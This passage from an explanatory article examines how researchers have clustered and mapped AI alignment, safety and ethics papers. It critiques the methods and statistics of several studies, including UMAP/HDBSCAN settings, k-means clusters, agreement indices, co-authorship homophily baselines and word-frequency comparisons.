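| UMAP | Number of neighbors | A higher number emphasizes broad structure over small groups |
| UMAP | Minimum distance | A higher value spreads texts out, making dense groups harder to find |
| UMAP | Number of dimensions | A higher number keeps more detail from the embeddings |
| HDBSCAN | Minimum cluster size | A higher number gives fewer, larger clusters |
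| HDBSCAN | Minimum samples | A higher number leaves more texts out as noise |
| HDBSCAN | Selection method | The "leaf" method gives many small clusters, while the default tends to give one or two very large ones and some small ones |

BERTopic doesn't require researchers to choose the number of topics, but their other choices still influence it. *The anatomy of Green AI technologies* (2025), which applied BERTopic to patent abstracts, warns that the output is highly sensitive to the UMAP and HDBSCAN settings. Its researchers tried several combinations and accepted only results that had 5 to 30 topics and left out less than 20 percent of the patents, which is a sensible way to get a readable map.

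LDA and BERTopic can also give very different results for the same texts. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) compared them on Reddit discussions about AI in education. The best LDA model had 18 topics, while HDBSCAN, BERTopic's clustering algorithm, consistently found only five. Even when the researchers got BERTopic to produce 11 topics, four of the LDA topics had no counterpart. One of the four was fear of losing jobs to AI, which BERTopic had scattered among broader topics.

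### Why distances on a flat map mislead

Researchers often show text clusters as colored dots on a two-dimensional plot. The plot cannot show all the distances between texts correctly, so a wide gap between two clusters does not necessarily mean a big difference in subject.

A flat plot of embeddings can distort the distances between texts. At most three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance apart. With four, the closest arrangement is a square, whose diagonals are 41 percent longer than its sides. In embeddings with 768 numbers, up to 769 texts can all be equally far from each other, but a flat plot would have to put some of them side by side and others at opposite edges.

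UMAP adds to the problem because it mainly keeps near neighbors together. If one gap on the plot is twice as wide as another, the texts it separates aren't necessarily twice as different. A cluster can also look scattered on the plot when its texts are close together in the original dimensions. *AI Safety Landscape*, a course project by Moiri Gamboni, clustered AI papers in 37 dimensions and then plotted them in two, where some of the clusters spread out.

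### Five clusters of papers and forum posts

The best-known text clustering of alignment research is in *Researching Alignment Research*, published in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected alignment writing from many sources and analyzed the two largest, arXiv and the AI Alignment Forum. They also published a shorter version on the forum, titled *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*.

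The researchers started with an existing bibliography from early 2020 and added papers they judged relevant, cautiously, to keep false positives to a minimum. The two sources contained 2,845 articles in total, but the reported cluster sizes add up to 3,201, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Kirchner and colleagues embedded each article's combined title and abstract with SPECTER, a model designed for scientific papers, and mapped the embeddings with UMAP. They set the number of neighbors to 250 because the map was unstable below 40. Since 250 is almost 9 percent of the corpus, the map emphasizes the field's broad structure and could easily blur a topic with only 50 articles.

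The clusters come from k-means, which places a chosen number of centers among the texts, assigns each text to its nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its texts, and repeats the last two steps. The number of centers was chosen with the elbow method, which finds the point after which adding centers does much less to reduce the total distance between texts and their nearest centers. If that distance were 100, 60, 40, 28 and 20 with one to five centers, then 18 and 17 with six and seven, the method would pick five.

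Kirchner and colleagues settled on five clusters. They named them by skimming the articles and considering what the most prolific authors usually wrote about:

| Cluster | Subject |
|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork for alignment research |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
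| AI governance | Political, economic, military and ethical sides of the transition to advanced AI |
| Value alignment | Learning what people prefer and stopping systems from acting against it |

These groups differ a lot from DeepMind's categories of specification, robustness and assurance. Two of the five names refer to a kind of system rather than a kind of problem, so work on one problem can fall into both. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), which reused the clusters to organize alignment research, lists adversarial training under both agent alignment and tool alignment. Developers now also build agents out of language models, so these two clusters would be harder to tell apart.

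K-means divides texts into as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the texts are spread evenly, so the elbow method does not prove that the field has five natural parts. The most prolific authors differed strongly between clusters, which gives the clusters some outside support, although Stuart Armstrong published heavily in all five.

### What the forum posts bring into view

According to Kirchner and colleagues, the alignment foundations cluster contained most of the field's seminal work, and most of the cluster appeared on the Alignment Forum. A study limited to journals and conferences would therefore miss much of it. That may partly explain why agent foundations had almost disappeared from the papers in *Whose Safety?* by 2025, though the later date probably matters too.

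Counting posts creates a bias, because a forum post can take much less work than a paper. Six researchers each had more than 60 articles in the data, which together make up more than 12 percent of the corpus if the six rarely wrote together. Of the five clusters, the foundations cluster was the most unequal, with a few people writing a large share of its articles. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that counting articles favors questions that are easy to write about, and that authors may leave some important topics undocumented because they consider the information dangerous.

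Forum posts and papers also differ in format, which can affect their embeddings. The clustering algorithm might therefore separate a post and a paper that make the same argument, partly because of their formats.

This weakens one of the study's conclusions. Kirchner and colleagues saw a gap on the map between alignment foundations and the two more applied clusters, agent and tool alignment, and took it as support for the view that foundations research was insular and poorly integrated with applied work. The gap could also come from the format of the posts or from UMAP's projection of the data into two dimensions. Adding more arXiv papers later filled part of the gap between foundations and agent alignment. Counting how often foundations posts and applied papers cite each other would be a better test.

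### The decline that wasn't there

The number of forum posts grew quickly up to 2022, but the number of arXiv papers appeared to fall in the last few years. Kirchner and colleagues had started with a bibliography from early 2020, so they suspected that their collection had missed recent papers and built a classifier to check.

A logistic regression model trained to distinguish the alignment papers in the dataset from other papers they cited achieved an AUC of 0.75. This means the model would score a randomly chosen alignment paper higher than a randomly chosen cited paper 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The score is moderate, but the task was fairly hard because alignment researchers often cite papers on similar subjects.

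Next, they ran the model on the papers in arXiv's AI category and kept those that scored at least 75 percent. They chose this cutoff after looking at how forum posts scored and skimming the papers. With the new papers included, arXiv output also rose rapidly.

The apparent decline was therefore an error caused by an outdated list. The exact growth rate is less certain, because the corrected count combines hand-picked papers with the output of a moderately accurate model. The search also covered only one arXiv category. Gamboni, who made the same choice, later called it a major mistake, because many safety papers, including the one that introduced AI control, are listed only under machine learning.

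AI Safety Info, a project that explains AI risk to the public, publishes a version of the dataset and asks users to cite the 2022 study.

### Clustering all of AI research

Kirchner and colleagues clustered a collection that they had already limited to alignment. Gamboni instead tried clustering AI research in general, using 112,313 papers from arXiv's AI category, and looking for safety topics afterwards. Gamboni tested hundreds of combinations of settings and kept the one that scored best for dense, well-separated clusters. That combination produced 153 clusters but left out 49.57 percent of the papers as noise, far above the 20 percent limit in the Green AI study.

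Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then read ten typical papers from each cluster, named the cluster and rated its relevance to AI safety from 0 to 1. The ratings make it possible to calculate a rough safety share:

| Clusters counted as safety | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 0.9 or higher | 4,527 | 4.0% |
| Rated 0.8 or higher | at least 10,836 | at least 9.6% |

Lowering the cutoff by 0.1 more than doubles the share of papers counted as safety research. The ratings are also questionable. Gemini gave 0.9 to a cluster of 1,593 papers on how self-driving cars move through dense traffic, and 0.8 to one on detecting heart disease from electrical recordings. Removing the traffic cluster would lower the share at the original cutoff from 4.0 to 2.6 percent. Half of the papers belong to no cluster, so they can't be counted as safety research.

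Gamboni found no clusters on existential risk or formal verification and blamed this on the missing machine learning category. The minimum cluster size of 96 papers may also have contributed.

Text clustering may work better for a first look at a collection than for counting its topics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used BERTopic to explore 3,555 papers about AI safety and AI ethics, then developed their own categories and sorted the papers by hand.

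### Measuring agreement with human categories

Most of these studies judge their clusters by whether the names make sense. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) compared theirs with categories assigned by hand. They assigned each of 692 publications on bias in AI to one of five domains and clustered the abstracts separately. HDBSCAN found four clusters and left only eight publications unclustered.

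They used two measures of agreement. The first, the adjusted Rand index, looks at pairs of papers. In an invented example, people sort six papers into the groups ABC and DEF, while an algorithm sorts them into AB and CDEF. There are 15 possible pairs. People put six pairs together, the algorithm puts seven together, and four pairs are together in both. Chance alone would produce 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 shared pairs. The index compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

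(4 − 2.8) / ((6 + 7)/2 − 2.8) = 0.32

A score of 1 means that the two groupings are identical, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict.

The second measure, normalized mutual information, measures how much knowing a paper's cluster reduces uncertainty about its human category. In the example, a paper is equally likely to be in either human category, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing its cluster reduces this by 0.46 bits. Dividing by the average uncertainty in the two groupings, 0.96 bits, gives a score of 0.48. The two measures can therefore give quite different scores for the same result, and neither score is the percentage of papers sorted correctly.

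Shrestha and colleagues got an adjusted Rand index of 0.53 and normalized mutual information of 0.47. They then repeated the analysis with UMAP's default settings, which produced three clusters and lower scores:

| | Chosen settings | Default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Normalized mutual information | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| **Share of each domain in its main cluster** | | |
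| General fairness (319 papers) | 80.6% | 90.0% |
| Language models (151) | 88.7% across two clusters | 90.1% |
| Health (115) | 87.0% | 80.9% |
| Recommender systems (69) | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Graph-based fairness (38) | 47.4% | not given |

Their conclusion that their domains hold up regardless of how they tuned the map is too strong. With the default settings, four domains each fall mostly into one cluster, but there are only three clusters, so at least two domains share one. The percentages stay high because merging two domains doesn't split either of them. The adjusted Rand index does penalize merging, and it fell by about a third.

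The 0.53 is probably also too high. Shrestha and colleagues tried 60 combinations of embedding model and UMAP settings and chose among them by how well each map separated the hand-assigned domains. They then clustered the texts on the chosen map. They state that they did not use the domain labels in clustering, but their selection method had already favored maps that matched the human categories. The default result of 0.36 is a fairer estimate, although it may still benefit from an embedding model chosen in this way.

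Having one fewer cluster than domains explains little of the disagreement between them. If the algorithm had merged the two smallest domains and reproduced the others exactly, the adjusted Rand index would still have been about 0.97.

Moderate agreement shows that the abstracts contain information about the human categories, since chance would give normalized mutual information of less than 0.01 for this many papers in so few groups. The five domains could still be the wrong way to divide the field.

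The disagreements can still be informative. Papers on graph-based fairness, which studies bias in data about connections such as social networks, were spread over all four clusters. Shrestha and colleagues suggest it is a method applied to many subjects rather than a subject of its own. The clustering may have grouped these papers by the problems they address. Interpretability papers could scatter in the same way on a map of safety research, since people use interpretability to study bias, deception and many other problems.

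A second set of human labels would make the scores easier to judge. If two people sorted the 692 papers independently and the adjusted Rand index between their labels was only 0.6, then 0.53 would be close to the best result to expect from an algorithm. If the index was 0.9, the algorithm would be missing a lot that people can see.

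## Safety and ethics research compared by authors and by words

Stanford HAI counts safety and fairness papers together as responsible AI, while the conference tracker puts them in separate classes. The better choice depends partly on whether AI safety and AI ethics are one field or two. Researchers have looked at who writes papers together, which words the papers use and whether the papers mention the other field, and the answer differs depending on the measure.

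### Sorting the papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, studied co-authorship at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI in general, five cover language, and three specialize in ethics or safety. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to select, from the matching papers' titles and abstracts, the 6,442 papers mainly about safety or ethics.

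The language model filtered the papers, and keyword matches determined how each one was classified. A paper's score is its number of safety matches divided by its total matches, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between means mixed. Authors are scored the same way, using all their papers.

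| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors (20,690) | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with at least two papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

The collaboration analysis uses only the authors in the last row. More than half of them matched keywords from both lists, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the two communities as "deeply insular". But one stray match is enough to class an author as mixed, and the lists contain closely related terms. "Explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so a paper on explaining loan decisions could be classed as either safety or ethics, depending on its wording.

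In a test on 225 hand-labeled papers, the keyword search found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but its false positive rates were 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. In the final search, 9.5 percent of the papers matched both lists. Far more should have matched both if false positives had been as common as in the test, so the final search was probably stricter than the tested version.

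The second filter, a language model, was meant to remove the false matches. It kept 98 percent of the matching papers from ICLR but only 53 percent of those from NeurIPS, although the two conferences publish similar work.

### What to compare 83 percent with

Homophily is the tendency of people to work with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measured it as the share of co-authorship links that join two authors from the same group, and got 83.1 percent.

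That number means little without a baseline, because some links would join authors from the same group even if everyone chose collaborators at random. If safety authors have a fraction p of all link ends and ethics authors have the rest, random mixing gives:

p² + (1 − p)²

If pairs formed at random, 50 percent would fall within the same group when the two groups are equal in size. With an 80/20 split, the figure would be 0.64 + 0.04, or 68 percent, so 83 percent would be much less impressive.

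The study's homophily table gives no baseline, but one can be calculated from its figures. Among links that involve a safety author, 73.5 percent join two safety authors. The equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2 percent. Both are lower than the overall 83.1 percent because a link between the groups is included in both groups' figures but counted only once in the total. The three figures are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining one of each.

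Safety authors then have about 55 percent of the link ends, so about 51 percent of links would fall within a group under random mixing. The observed 83 percent is roughly two-thirds of the way from that baseline to complete separation.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network that links two papers if they share an author. Its homophily was 71.2 percent, and the same calculation gives a baseline of about 52 percent. The papers are therefore only about 40 percent of the way from there to complete separation.

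### How the labels create part of the divide

The calculation above has no category for mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of the network. Roytburg and Miller can't simply have left them out, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together. Pure authors have no papers with the other field's keywords. Any paper the two shared would match keywords from at least one list, so at least one of them would no longer be pure.

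Pure safety and pure ethics authors therefore can't be directly linked, even if they are willing to work together. The 17% of links that run between the groups presumably come from mixed authors, whom the analysis assigned to whichever side they leaned toward.

A broader problem is that the same papers determine both the links and the labels. Suppose researchers choose their collaborators and subjects at random, half of all papers are about safety and half about ethics, and every author writes three papers and gets the label of the majority. Two authors who share a safety paper each have a 75 percent chance of being labeled as safety researchers, because they get the ethics label only if their other two papers are both about ethics. They get the same label 62.5 percent of the time (9/16 + 1/16), even though nobody prefers either group. Authors who write all their papers together always get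 the same label.

Roytburg and Miller compared their network with two kinds of randomized network, one with the labels shuffled among the authors and one with the links rewired so that each author kept the same number. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either kind. However, neither test rules out that collaborators share a label because they share papers, since both break the connection between an author's label and the papers that produced it. A fairer test would label each pair of collaborators using only the papers they did not write together. Homophily would probably fall, though it's hard to say by how much.

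The language model's instructions could have widened the gap further. The model could categorize a paper as safety or ethics but not both, and it had to reject papers only loosely related to either field, so it might have excluded a paper that combined a little of each. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that dividing the fields differently could change their results.

### Steps between authors

A less direct measure is the number of steps between two authors. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. The table gives the percentage of author pairs connected within a given number of steps.

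| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | Average of the two | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 33.8% |

Pairs from different groups are 44 percent less likely than the same-group average to be connected within three steps. The difference shrinks to 12 percent within five steps and 3 percent within seven, where it is no longer statistically significant.

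The average also obscures that safety authors are better connected to each other than ethics authors are. Within five steps, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a safety author (16.9 percent) than to another ethics author (15.0 percent), which doesn't look much like two closed communities.

Roytburg and Miller instead emphasize a comparison with shuffled labels, under which 21.5 percent of cross-group pairs would be connected within five steps, compared with 16.9 percent in the real data. But the average for same-group pairs, 19.3 percent, is also below 21.5 percent, so the lower cross-group figure isn't clear evidence of a divide. One likely reason both figures are lower is that shuffling gives safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more connections.

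### Authors who bridge the groups

A small number of authors connect the two groups. Roytburg and Miller found that 58.0 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers passed through the top 1 percent of authors by number of links, or about 46 people. The top 5 percent, about 228 people, were on 88.1 percent of the chains. The abstract gives a similar figure for 5 percent of papers, but the results table is about authors.

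Most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. When the labels were shuffled, the top 1 percent of authors were still on 52.9 percent of the chains, and the top 5 percent were on 86.4 percent. In any network with a few very prolific authors, most of the shortest chains pass through them.

The study then removed the best-connected authors to see how much the network depended on them. The table shows the share of cross-group chains that pass through the top 5 percent.

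| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Roytburg and Miller describe the connection between the fields as extremely fragile and write that it decays much faster than in the randomized networks. But in their table, for the top 5 percent, the share fell less in the real network (37 percentage points) than in the networks with shuffled labels (39) or rewired links (59).

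They also point out that the top 1 percent's share drops to zero after 100 authors are removed. It drops to zero in both randomized networks too, perhaps because those 100 authors include everyone who was in the top 1 percent. A share of chains also doesn't indicate how many chains are left, so it is a poor measure of whether the two groups are still connected.

The change in homophily is better evidence that bridging authors matter. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1 to 85.8 percent, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7 percent. Cross-group links fell from about 17 in every 100 to about 9, so the removed authors had more than their share of them. This could mean that a few senior people connect the two fields, or that anyone who writes enough papers eventually writes one with a keyword from the other list.

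### Comparing the words

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared AI safety and AI ethics research mainly by the text of the papers. They sorted about 3,550 papers by source instead of by keyword. The ethics set has 1,770 papers and includes the full proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. The safety set has 1,780 papers, combining 383 from their earlier systematic review with 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 organizations, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood Research.

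This avoids one kind of circularity, since two sets chosen by keyword would naturally use different words. But it still puts every paper in only one class, so a paper on managing the risk of adversarial attacks counts as ethics because it appeared at AIES. The study also deliberately excludes "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is one of the most likely places to find overlap.

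The safety set may also contain research that has little to do with safety. It includes a paper on learning rates in reinforcement learning and another on training an open-source language model with data of mixed quality. General machine learning papers like these would make safety research look more technical, and so less like ethics research, than it is.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found their VOSviewer maps and BERTopic groupings too coarse for comparing individual risks, but a simpler comparison of word frequencies showed clear differences. Words about injustice, racial disparity, facial recognition and recourse (a person's ability to challenge or change an automated decision) appeared almost only in the ethics papers, while those about catastrophic risks, backdoor attacks and out-of-distribution errors appeared almost only in the safety papers.

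The papers in both sets still covered many of the same problems, such as opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Both sets also included research on learning what people value. In this area, safety papers are often about how to get a system to follow human preferences, while ethics papers are more likely to be about whose preferences it should follow.

The texts of safety and ethics papers also became more similar over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower otherwise. They found that the average similarity between safety and ethics papers from the same year rose. Most of the change came from safety papers moving closer to the average of the whole ethics set, while ethics papers moved less toward the average safety paper.

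This may be real convergence, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools could also be making scientific prose more uniform. The popularity of language models could have a similar effect, because two abstracts that mention chatbots will look more alike even if one is about bias and the other about deception. The sources of the safety papers also matter, because the earlier review stopped in November 2023 and the safety papers from later years come only from the selected organizations and researchers.

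A third set of papers, on an unrelated part of computer science, would help separate these explanations. If safety papers had moved toward that set just as quickly, the cause would probably be writing style or a shared interest in language models. Using only papers from before ChatGPT's release would remove most of the effect of AI writing tools but leave much less data.

### Whether papers mention the other field

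Safety and ethics papers can share words and problems without acknowledging the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to analyze the full texts and found that 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never refer to the other field.

The model also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. These scores put the papers into four groups:

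| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement (little engagement or combination) | about 96% | about 95% |
| Radical confrontation (engages but doesn't combine) | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence (combines but barely engages) | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging (does both) | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing, for instance by arguing that fear of future catastrophes obscures present harms. Safety papers more often presented both fields' concerns together without discussing how the fields disagreed.

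The instructions set a demanding standard for engagement, so "disengagement" need not mean a refusal to talk. A safety paper that studied fairness would get the lowest engagement score unless it discussed AI ethics as a field or the relationship between ethics and safety. Researchers proposing a better defense against adversarial examples have little reason to discuss either. The figures also need a baseline, as homophily does, because most papers in any specialty probably say little about neighboring specialties.

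Disengaged safety and ethics papers overlap a fair amount in subject matter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up a separate list of risks and mitigation strategies for each field and could assign a paper categories from either list. Among disengaged papers, 17 percent of the categories assigned to ethics papers and 28 percent of those assigned to safety papers came from the other field's list. Nobody independently checked these assignments, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

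The overlap depends heavily on the topic. About 31 percent of the critical bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning and 25 percent with learning rewards, while each topic appeared in about 10 percent of disengaged papers. None of the 59 critical bridging papers dealt with robustness and adversarial attacks, which appeared in 20 percent of disengaged papers. If the fields are merging, they are merging much more around human values than around technical robustness.

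The engagement scores are only moderately reliable. The two researchers checked 272 papers, including all those the model had first placed in the three small groups. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures partly reflect how persuasive those reasons were.

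### A network of 200 chosen papers

Co-authorship can also make safety research look unusually unified. In the 2026 forum post *What holds AI safety together?*, social science PhD students mapped co-authorship across 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and chains of co-authors connected over 95 percent of the authors in a single network.

The students also measured whether institutions mostly worked with others of the same type, such as universities with universities and companies with companies. The assortativity was 0.087, where 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation. The safety and ethics authors in *Mind the Gap!* would score about 0.66 on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in many ways, but it shows that co-authorship can reveal a sharp divide or almost none, depending on how researchers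 label the people or institutions.

Authors with more than one affiliation seemed to keep the network connected. They made up less than 10 percent of all authors but over 60 percent of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, which measures how often an author lies on the shortest paths between others. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were more central in the network.

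The choice of papers may explain some of this. The students wanted to represent what people in the field regard as its canon, so they started with landmark papers and checked their selection against four reading lists:

- the best AI safety posts on LessWrong
- recommendations from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)
- Boaz Barak's syllabus for a course at Harvard
- the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks

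A commenter, josh l, objected that the set reflected what these particular sources "treat as canon", which shaped the conclusions. About 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone, so a set built from citations would be much larger and could look very different. Thieser, who wrote the post with a colleague, replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and asked for suggestions to balance the selection.

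Another commenter pointed out that the fellowship program MATS had contributed to about 185 papers, almost as many as were in the whole set. Such programs often draw mentors from universities, and fellows may list the university where they are studying as their affiliation. Universities could therefore look central partly because they get credit for work that a fellowship program organized.

The reading lists also limit what the network can show about ethics. An ethics researcher would appear in it only if people in AI safety already considered their work important, so the network can't show how often safety researchers collaborate with people whose work isn't on the lists.

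The students plan to add a comparison with another area, possibly research on AI capabilities. *Mind the Gap!* would also benefit from one. If computer vision and language researchers at the same conferences also had a homophily of around 83 percent, the gap between safety and ethics would look like ordinary specialization.
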